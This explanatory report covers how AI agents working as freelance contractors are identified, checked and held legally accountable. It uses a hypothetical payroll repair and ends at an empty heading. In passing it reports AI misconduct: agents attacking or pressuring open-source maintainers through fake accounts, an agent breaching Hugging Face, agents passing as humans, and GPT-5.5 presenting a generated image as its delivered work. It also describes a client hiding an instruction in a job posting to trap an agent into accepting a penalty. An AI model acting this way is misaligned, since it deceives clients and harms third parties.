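# Identity, registration and accountability for AI agents working as remote contractors

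## What does it mean for an AI agent to work as a remote contractor?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or payments. Unlike a chatbot that only answers the person typing to it, an agent can log in to a website, change a company's code, send an email or buy something. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes agents from traditional software such as sorting programs, which carry out exact instructions, because agents can work from incomplete ones. An agent that can act online and work from incomplete instructions can take on jobs that companies give to freelancers over the internet, where client and contractor may never meet.

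Remote freelancing works between strangers because several institutions hold records of who the contractor is. The platform has checked a passport, the bank has a name and address, and the tax office has a taxpayer number. Normally these records identify the human who did the work. When an agent does the work, they may instead identify someone who merely owns the account or has rented out their name. Some researchers propose rules like those for banks, which would tie each working agent to a person or company responsible for it.

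Suppose a company's payroll software starts miscalculating overtime, and the company offers $2,000 on a freelance platform to have it fixed. An AI agent takes the job and starts two sub-agents, one to trace the fault through the code and the other to write and run tests on the repair. All three need access to a system that holds every employee's salary, bank details and tax number, so the possible loss is far larger than the fee.

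### Who is involved

The *principal* is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. The *operator* configures and runs the agent. The *developer* trained the underlying model, and the *client* hires the contractor and opens its systems to it. One company can fill several of these roles, and a principal with some technical skill can be its own operator. They can also be strangers to one another in different countries, as in this invented but unexceptional version of the payroll job:

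| Party | Role in the payroll contract | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Repairs the software with two sub-agents | Rented servers in Ireland |
| Principal | A consultant who owns the platform account and collects the fee | Portugal |
| Operator | A firm that sets up and hosts agents for paying customers | Singapore |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | United States |
| Client | The company with the faulty payroll software | Canada |

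Some real arrangements are more complex than this table shows. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that one company may run a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a third party. At the other extreme, a user can run a model on private or rented hardware with no service provider.

The words "agent" and "principal" come from the law, but they can mislead when applied to AI. In the legal definition that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. An AI agent does not consent, and because it is not a legal entity, the client cannot sue it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that the user delegates a task much as a human principal would, but the developer also has a role because it decides what the agent can do. The consultant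 in Portugal therefore gives the orders but does not fully control how the agent carries them out.

Sub-agents add a step to tracing who requested the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, the main agent is the testing sub-agent's user, and anyone who wants to find the consultant has to follow the request back through the main agent.

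### The contract, step by step

Upwork, a large American freelance marketplace, publishes rules detailed enough to follow the payroll job from start to finish.

Working as a remote contractor begins with an account. Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* allows each person one main account, in the name they use in everyday life. They may not share, sell or transfer it, or let anyone else log in and work on their behalf. The contractor's identity ties a work history to one person and makes a ban a real penalty, since the person cannot simply start again under another name.

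Upwork can then require an **identity check**, with a government photo ID and a short video call or phone photo to compare the freelancer's face with the profile picture. The name must be the same on the ID, the withdrawal method and the tax information. Freelancers who do not complete a required check cannot submit proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings. Upwork checks clients too, and those who fail cannot post jobs. Clients can see that a freelancer has passed but cannot see the documents, so they rely on Upwork to confirm that a real person holds the account.

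At the **offer** stage, identity determines who is making the promise. Since August 2026, freelancers have been able to connect their own AI agents to Upwork, always through an authenticated account. Upwork (2026) says these agents can draft proposals and submit finished work, among other things. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), a third-party record, gives the terms for the earlier trial. An agent could search and read freely. It could also draft a proposal or message, but the user had to confirm it, and a label had to disclose that an AI agent had written it. Only the user, logged in on Upwork's own page, could sign a contract or move money. The user was responsible for everything the agent did.

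Under those terms the consultant is the contractor, and "the agent takes the job" is shorthand. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such an agent as a proxy inside the user's account, which may do what the account holder permits but gains no right of its own to be on the platform. This works as long as the consultant uses the official connection. But an *undeclared agent*, one that passes as a human, can use the consultant's password instead. *Back to the Future*, by staff of NIST, the American standards agency, reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents, and that an online service may then struggle to tell the agent from the human.

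**Access to systems** is the most dangerous step. The client creates a login for its payroll software and gives it to the contractor. The client needs to know the contractor's identity to decide whether to allow access to salary data, and later to identify who took each action in the system's logs. A platform's badge helps little with either, because it shows that a real person holds the account, not who or what will use the login. If the main agent and both sub-agents share the login, the logs will show a single user.

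The client may not have agreed to sub-agents. According to an older Upwork community page, freelancers could subcontract work on fixed-price contracts, but on hourly contracts they could do so only through an agency. This rule makes sense for people, but it is unclear whether a second copy of the same software counts as a subcontractor.

Identity matters least at **delivery**. According to Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*, the client of a fixed-price contract has 14 days to approve the work or request changes. In that time, the client can run the repaired software on last month's hours, regardless of who wrote the code. Identity matters more if an error appears only at the end of the year, because the client then has to find the contractor again.

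For **payment**, the platform holds the client's $2,000 in escrow until the client approves the work or a dispute ends. The name match on the withdrawal account keeps the fee from going to someone the platform has never checked. The **tax form** ties the income to a taxpayer. An agent has no passport or taxpayer number, so a person or company must supply both, which gives the platform a human to hold responsible even when software did all the work.

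In a **dispute**, the platform needs an identified party it can hold to the outcome. A freelancer whose client withholds payment can file a claim, and the parties can then go to arbitration. If only one of them pays for arbitration, Upwork releases the escrowed funds to that party. It suspends users who ignore the outcome. Upwork does not protect contractors for work without a funded milestone or work that does not match the agreed scope. The process also deals with the money in escrow, and the client's losses may be many times that $2,000 if the repair underpays 300 employees or a sub-agent copies their bank details to an outside server. The client will then want a defendant with a known address and some assets.

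### What "know your customer" involves

Upwork cites the American government's know-your-customer programme as one of its reasons for checking identities. *Know your customer*, or KYC, is the four-part duty of banks and similar firms to establish who their customers are and to keep monitoring them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes its purpose as linking financial transactions to identifiable persons to detect money laundering and fraud.

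- **Identify.** The firm collects the details that a customer gives, typically a name, date of birth, address and identification number.
- **Verify.** It tests those details against documents, databases or a live image of the customer's face.
- **Find the beneficial owner.** If the customer is a company, the firm looks for the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Were the consultant to invoice through a company that belonged to another company, this step would lead through both.
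- **Monitor.** The firm compares what the customer does with what it would expect. A lone consultant who suddenly collects fees from forty simultaneous contracts, and forwards the money abroad within the hour, should attract attention.

Identification and verification are the easiest parts to automate and the easiest to defeat with a *straw principal*, someone who lends or rents out a real identity so that another party can act behind it. The checks pass because the passport is genuine and the face matches. North Korean remote workers have exploited this weakness with the help of "laptop farms", homes where accomplices keep employers' computers running. Protection against straw principals therefore depends more on finding the person in control and on monitoring.

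Banking rules also cover less than the payroll client needs, because a bank mainly needs to know whose money it is handling, while the client must also know who is working inside its systems. Proposals to fill that gap are loosely called *know your agent*, or KYA. Many of them involve an agent ID, an identifier that links to information about an agent or one running copy of it.

### Four questions that get merged

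In these proposals, "identity" often covers four separate questions: who the agent is, what it may do, what it did, and who pays if something goes wrong.

Security engineers already treat most of them separately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the same standards agency, deals separately with identification, authentication (proof that whoever presents an identity is entitled to it), authorization and auditing, but does not cover compensation. The planned project focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where the organization has some control over them. It leaves for later the payroll client's problem, which is external agents from untrusted sources.

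The question "Who is this?" has more than one useful answer. In their report on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an agent profile with separate entries for the principal, the underlying model and the company providing the agent. The client might want the consultant's name for a lawsuit and the model's name for a security review.

*What may it do?* is about permission. The client might let the agent change the overtime module and read test data, but not export bank details. Hadfield and colleagues give this its own entry too, covering the scope of the authority and who granted it. A client that knows the consultant personally can still make the mistake of giving the agent an administrator's password.

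The answer to *What did it do?* depends on having records that distinguish the agent's actions from those of its sub-agents and the client's own staff. Booth and colleagues also ask how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization, so that nobody can plausibly deny them afterwards.

Technical work on identity does least to answer the question *Who pays?* *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organization that deployed it. Even when the law settles who is responsible, the injured party may not be paid because, as Arbel and colleagues observe, a principal may be dead, bankrupt, hard to find or beyond the court's jurisdiction. On the other hand, if the consultant had left a large enough deposit with the platform, the client could recover its loss without ever learning the consultant's name.

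### Why agents strain rules made for people

Identity rules for humans rely on the ordinary, unstated fact that a person has one body, works in one place at a time and is hard to counterfeit. Arbel and colleagues write that AI systems "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will."

**Copying** weakens the value of a track record. A human freelancer has limited hours, so a five-star rating is a fair guide to who will do the work. But the operator in Singapore can run a hundred copies of a well-rated agent on a hundred contracts in the same afternoon, each with different instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore attach their proposed IDs to the *instance*, roughly one session with one user and its own history, because two instances of the same system can behave differently and an attacker may have hijacked only one. Ordinary accounts show which user an agent belongs to, but don't distinguish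 between that user's agents.

**Splitting** occurs in the payroll job when the main agent starts its sub-agents. Chan and colleagues suggest recording which instance created which, so that an investigator can trace a harmful action back to its origin. **Merging** makes tracing harder, because once both sub-agents return their findings to the main agent, an error in the finished repair could have come from either. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID scheme to track these splits and merges, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

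The operator can also **swap the model**, perhaps for a cheaper one, halfway through the contract. The account, name and rating stay the same, but a different system now has access to the salary data. A client would probably notice if a different human joined Wednesday's video call, but may see no sign that the model has changed. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and find no settled point at which the original agent ends and a new one begins.

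**Deletion** prevents the client from questioning the agents that did the work. If the operator closes both sub-agents on delivery and the overtime error surfaces in December, the client will have only the logs, provided the operator kept them. Deletion also makes punishment less effective. Suspension hurts a human freelancer, who has only one identity, but a principal loses almost nothing by discarding an agent and starting another. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

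Most of these difficulties concern how to count agents, which can copy or split in ways a principal cannot. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which picks out the agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. If a rule aims only to find the consultant in Portugal, it hardly matters whether three agents repaired the payroll software or one agent in three parts. But even thin identification sometimes requires telling agents apart. If two contractors' agents were both in the payroll system during the week it broke, the client has to know which agent made the change before it can bill anyone.

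## Are AI agents already taking work and hiring online?

AI agents can already do some freelance jobs to a professional standard. In the most realistic test of contract work, the leading agent in July 2026 produced work a client would accept on about one project in six. Some agents also post jobs for humans, in small numbers and with little success so far. Researchers know much less about how often agents work or hire than about what they can do. There seems to be no public count of the contracts agents complete on ordinary freelance platforms, and one would be hard to make because an undeclared agent looks like any other freelancer in a platform's data.

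### What agents can do as contractors

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. They gathered 240 projects, mostly by paying experienced Upwork freelancers for samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the necessary files and the human professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the human 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together the projects were worth about $144,000.

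For each project, an agent gets the brief and the files and is told not to ask questions. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

Scores were very low at launch in October 2025. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, which would have earned it $1,720. GPT-5 passed on 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

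Those numbers are out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores, from July 2026: 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has the same three models at the top. Some press coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Developers have released stronger models since, so 15.8% is probably too low for December.

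Part of the rise comes from better set-ups. The launch agents could spend at most $30 per project. In July each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Models and set-ups changed together, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much each contributed. This hardly matters for the question of who is taking contracts, since a principal who wants the fee can use the better set-up too. The budget matters more, because spending $150 leaves only $50 of the fee on a $200 project but $1,850 on the $2,000 payroll repair.

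The benchmark does not show whether an agent would manage the payroll repair, because its rules exclude such jobs on several grounds. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, which evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, as well as work on a client's live systems and work that needs conversation with the client. They also dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it, which lowers the score, and the Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Leaving out client conversation, however, makes the job easier, because the agent never has to ask which overtime rule applies, as the consultant's agent would. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about three such benchmarks, whose tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so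 even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The July results also show that an automated check can pass work that human evaluators reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with an attractive picture that came from an image generator instead of the model. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the model in the right software. A client that leaves the 14-day review of the payroll repair to another AI system may therefore pay for work that a competent human would have sent back.

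### How much contract work they actually do

Benchmark scores measure agents' ability, but not whether they win contracts. There is little evidence on actual contracts, and most of it comes from Upwork, which has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), chief executive Hayden Brown said the company had let clients assign work to agents in experiments during 2025. Brown said that agents alone were "highly incapable" of finishing the work, and that completion rates rose by 70% or more when a human freelancer joined in. Brown did not give the number of jobs or the initial completion rate, and Upwork was about to sell such human-agent pairs to its customers. The finding is plausible given the low benchmark scores of 2025, but the agents tested are now old.

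If humans and agents normally work in pairs, the line between a human contractor and an agent contractor is blurred. A freelancer who has an agent write nine-tenths of the code still signs the contract under a real name and collects the fee, and nobody else knows how much the agent wrote. Outsiders also don't know how much of the work AI does for people who use it while working under false names, as some North Korean remote workers do.

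Studies of the freelance market do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study made with Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. This shows what clients want to buy, but not whether a human or an agent does the work. A human may do all of an AI-related project, while an undeclared agent does a bookkeeping job. Upwork had over two million job posts in 2025, so even a tiny share of undeclared agents would amount to thousands of contracts, but no one has measured that share.

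### Agents that hire people

Agents also try to hire. Brown said that clients' agents visit Upwork, try to create accounts and try to post jobs that they cannot do themselves. She called this "a small volume" and said the agents are not very good at it because they don't clearly understand the work they want done. She expects demand from such agents to grow, though her company would profit if it did. Her account of the present deserves more weight than her forecast because Upwork sees its own traffic, but it can only cover agents that the company recognised. An agent that posted a sensible job from an established client's account might go unnoticed.

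RentAHuman launched in February 2026 as a marketplace where agents could hire people. Its own figures are about sign-ups, which measure how many people would like the work rather than how many got any. The founder's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and in early December it advertised over 787,000 profiles. If these figures are accurate, growth had nearly stopped after the burst of publicity.

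The number of jobs was far smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February. The homepage that day advertised 12,049 "total bounties", the site's word for paid tasks. The site had apparently counted vacancies as jobs, because the 303 listings had room for exactly 12,049 workers. A single listing could have hundreds of openings for people to follow a social media page. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired.

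Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried the platform as a worker for two days and "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), carried by Ars Technica. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that no agent contacted Rogers at a rate of $20 an hour or at $5. Rogers then applied for tasks. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers hesitated. Two days in the platform's first weeks are a small sample, but Mehta and Deshkumar had a similar experience. One of them followed an Instagram page for a listed task, submitted proof and never received payment.

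In February, the site's labels did not reveal how many of the employers were agents. Nearly every listing was labelled "human", including all 99 that had arrived through channels meant for software. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that the labels had become more varied by the end of May, in a larger collection that excluded advertisements and other posts that were not really jobs.

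| Label on the requester | 20 February 2026 (Mehta and Deshkumar) | 31 May 2026 (YeckehZaare) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | 676 |
| Agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
| Something else | 3 | 31 |
| Listings in total | 303 | 779 |

The rise from 0 to 72 could mean more agents, more honest labels or both. The 72 listings also came from only 20 display names, and users or platforms apply the labels without proof. The February count of 99 doesn't measure autonomous agents either, because a human can post through a software channel with a simple script, and an agent can operate a web browser and look like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 99 as a minimum for automated posting, but the number from agents acting on their own initiative could be higher or lower.

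The counts indicate that this market was small in the first half of 2026. More than half of the May listings were already cancelled. YeckehZaare also searched two rival sites and found one listing on the first and none on the second. In August, the first had no open listings and the second had four. If agents hire people on a large scale, they do it somewhere else, perhaps through their principals' ordinary client accounts.

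RentAHuman also requires more identification from workers than from employers. Of the 779 listings in May, 241 asked for evidence that identified the individual worker, but workers could not reliably learn whether the employer was a person or a program, or whose program it was. JURIST's commentary notes that the hiring agent usually has a company or developer behind it that connected it to the platform. In Adi's case the errand gave a clue, since the flowers were promoting a startup. Without such a clue, a worker would have only the employer's display name.

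### What the platforms allow

Upwork allows agents that use its official connection but treats other automation as a violation. In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) says that new automated systems detect "unauthorized bot usage," among other things. The company also added more tests to tell humans from bots at sign-in, password resets and phone verification.

These measures work better against crude automation than against a freelancer who hands an agent the password after signing in. Upwork reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% in a year, but the figure can only include bad actors that Upwork identified. The number of identity-verified freelancers grew by 22% in 2025, although verification does not show who does the work.

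According to the report, Upwork is going beyond policing by rebuilding its reputation system to provide "credibility indicators for freelancers, clients, and AI agents". A separate rating for agents would give the payroll client more information than the consultant's star rating does, but only if Upwork can detect when the operator has swapped the model.

RentAHuman takes the opposite approach and invites agents. Mehta and Deshkumar describe three ways to post a job there: through the website, with a software key that the platform issues, or through a connection built for AI agents. The platform's server assigns a different kind of identifier to each route. In February it therefore had a fairly good record of which jobs came through software, but the platform labelled those jobs "human". Displaying the route would have taken almost no effort and given workers better information, although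 it would not have told them who the principal was.

### Tracing an agent after it has done harm

Early in 2026 an AI agent's account attacked a maintainer of an open-source project, one of the people who decide which outside changes to accept into the software. The account's owner was unknown. The maintainer could see what the account had published but could not trace it to a principal, the person or organization the agent was acting for. The payroll client would be in the same position if the consultant's name turned out to be false.

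One agent can also pose as several people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, a model created fake accounts to put pressure on a maintainer. The institute was responsible for the run and could connect the accounts to it. Someone who saw only the accounts could have mistaken the agent for several people who agreed. Freelance platforms that rely on reviews have reason to worry about this, because a principal could use fake accounts to praise its own agent or bury a complaint.

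The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was more serious than either dispute. It was eventually traced to OpenAI's agents, but only after the intrusion. OpenAI is a large company with a known address, so an injured party would at least know whom to ask for compensation. They might well not know this if the operator were a private person with a rented server.

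None of the targets had hired the agent, so the maintainers and Hugging Face had no contract with a principal, no money in escrow and no platform they could ask for a passport on file. Identity checks at hiring would protect the payroll client, but these targets could have used them only if the agent's accounts elsewhere online were linked to the same record.

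## Who is legally answerable for an agent's contract?

The principal is usually answerable for an agent's contract. American statutes, a United Nations model law and the best-known decision on a chatbot all treat the software as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it does. If the consultant's agent takes the payroll job, the client's contract is with the consultant. The client can sometimes also sue the operator, the developer or the platform, but its case against them is usually weaker.

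### Why software is not an agent in law

Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it cannot consent to the role. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often consult, discussed AI agents in a 2026 article. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither. On this view, the software's ability to work unsupervised makes no legal difference.

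Negotiating through software instead of a human assistant both helps and hurts the consultant's client. Suppose a human assistant promised something the consultant had forbidden. A court would ask whether the assistant had authority, which depends partly on what the assistant reasonably believed the consultant wanted. If the assistant lacked authority, and the client had no good reason to think otherwise, the consultant could escape the promise and the client could often sue the assistant instead. Software has no legally recognised beliefs, so the consultant cannot easily argue that it exceeded its authority, but the client also has no assistant to sue.

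A company that supplies software can still be an agent in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. The operator in Singapore might likewise be the consultant's agent if it did more than rent out software.

Agency law also helps explain why principals struggle to control AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to analyse agents that know things their principals don't and have wide discretion over how to act. Kolt warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The consultant may therefore have to answer for conduct that no human could have supervised closely.

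### How the agent's acts become the user's

American law had rules for automated contracts long before today's AI. The main one is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The commissioners say the intention needed for such a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

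Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act performed through an electronic agent. The commissioners were thinking mainly of ordering systems that followed preset instructions, but they also foresaw software that could learn and change its own instructions. They left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

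The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code) protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for attribution, so a court has to find one in other law.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers a fuller test. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, including by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The accompanying guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who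 controlled its settings and who benefited. The operator in Singapore controls some of the settings, but the consultant sent the agent to win this job and collects the fee, so the consultant has the strongest link to the agent.

Attribution establishes whose act it was, but ordinary contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) determines whether that person owes anything.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this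 to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and awarded Moffatt C$812.02.

The Air Canada case is a limited precedent because courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada never explained its argument. The dispute was also over a misleading statement rather than a contract the chatbot had made. But PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are also making other businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented.

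### Whom the payroll client can sue

The table shows the client's usual legal grounds in three kinds of failure, assuming for now that the client knows who the consultant is and can take the consultant to court. The details depend on which country's law governs the contract.

| Failure | Principal | Operator | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts terms the principal never saw | Breach of contract | Usually none | None | Usually none |
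| The agent damages the client's data | Breach of contract, negligence | Negligence in setting up the agent | Negligence, or product liability in a few cases | Only for breaking its own promises |
| The client believed it was hiring a person | Misrepresentation, breach of a clause requiring personal work | Only if it helped to deceive the client | Only if it helped to deceive the client | Only if its own statements were false |

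### Terms the principal never saw

Suppose the agent promises in a chat that the consultant will pay $500 for every day the repair is late. The consultant learns of the promise ten days after the deadline, when the client demands $5,000. Under UETA, not knowing about the promise is no defence.

The platform's rules could lead to a different result. Upwork's earlier trial, for example, required users to confirm each message that an agent drafted. If both sides had accepted those rules as their procedure for attribution, the consultant could argue that an unconfirmed promise did not count. But the official connection would not have sent an unconfirmed message, so the agent had probably logged in with the consultant's password. That would mean the consultant had broken the rules that offered this protection, while the client saw only a promise from the consultant's account.

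The consultant has a better defence if the client set a trap, for example by hiding an instruction in the job description that made the agent accept a $50,000 penalty. Under an optional rule that UNCITRAL offers countries for such cases, the client could not rely on the agent's action if the consultant could not reasonably have expected it and the client knew, or should have known, that the consultant did not expect it. The rule does not protect a consultant who is merely surprised by the agent's action if the client acted in good faith.

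UETA leaves an electronic agent's own errors to the ordinary law of mistake, but it specially protects humans who make an error when dealing with someone else's agent. A sole trader who typed $20,000 instead of $2,000 could cancel the offer if the agent had given no chance to correct it. The trader would have to report the error promptly and return anything received, without having benefited from it. The agent's user can remove this risk by adding a confirmation screen.

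The consultant may be able to recover the $5,000 from the operator under their own service contract. Businesses can also agree in advance who bears the risk of an agent's mistakes. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but as of May the European Law Institute had not approved them.

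### Damage to the client's data

Suppose the testing sub-agent runs its tests on the live database and overwrites three years of pay records, which cost $60,000 to restore. If the consultant promised to keep the records intact, the client only has to show that the promise was broken. If the consultant promised only reasonable care, or the client sues for negligence, the client must also prove that the consultant was careless. Letting an agent change a live database without a backup would be good evidence of that.

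But a careful user's agent can also do damage. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. A consultant who took every sensible precaution might owe nothing for the $60,000 loss. Blycha and colleagues partly answer this concern. The legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and published incidents have already shown agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions. The client still has to identify a precaution that the consultant failed to take. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would remove that burden, but Blycha and colleagues describe it as an open question for those who deploy agents.

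California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill that introduced this rule, AB 316, became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Where California law applies, the rule covers the developer, the operator and the consultant. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else, such as a client that handed over an administrator's password and kept no backups.

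If the agent entered parts of the system that were off limits, the client would again seek redress from the consultant first. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), a federal appeals court held that whoever directs an agent into a password-protected website is responsible for the access. The ruling concerns access, so it does not settle who pays for damage the agent does once inside.

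The payroll client cannot use the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive to claim against the developer, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose family photos the same agent had destroyed might have a claim, since the directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Blycha and colleagues note that courts assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

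A negligence claim against the developer is possible but uncertain. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify how much care a developer owes to outsiders, but a decision could take years.

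The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the same companies but does not give the client a right to damages. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses one in its work. Here the operator would probably be the provider and the consultant the deployer. Repairing overtime calculations is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, whose employment category covers uses such as recruitment, promotion and monitoring workers. If it were, the deployer would have to assign people to oversee the agent. It would also have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which would help the client trace the overwritten records. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

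### A client that thought it was hiring a person

Suppose instead that the repair works, but the client later discovers that software did it. If the consultant's profile promised "I do all the work myself", or the agent wrote "I'm a person, I'll look at it tonight", the client can allege misrepresentation. The client must show that the statement was false and that the client relied on it. A court may then award damages or let the client cancel the contract. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the consultant is as responsible for the agent's message as for the profile.

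An operator's silence about using an AI agent is harder to challenge, because contractors often have no general duty to disclose how they work. The AI Act has narrowed this gap since August 2026 by requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. However, this duty falls on the operator as provider, and regulators enforce it.

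Even a client that proves deception may recover little. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal aimed to put the passenger in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and was awarded the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees. By the same method, if agents usually did such repairs for $600, the payroll client might recover $1,400 of its $2,000. If the work was worth the full fee, the client might recover nothing. Its claim would be larger if the deception caused other costs, such as an investigation into who had received the employees' data.

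The tool theory weakens any claim the client might also make under a clause that forbids subcontracting. If the agent is merely a tool, the consultant has not passed the work to anyone, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet has not subcontracted. The same applies to the two sub-agents. The client has a better argument if the operator's staff did part of the work, because the operator is a separate company.

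A clause that requires the consultant to do the work personally is somewhat stronger, but the consultant could argue that people also use tools when they do work personally. The client would do better to state that no AI system may do the work or access the payroll database without the client's written consent. The Model Law's rule that automated contracts are valid would not override such a clause, because UNCITRAL explicitly allows contracts that require human involvement.

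### Does existing law already suffice?

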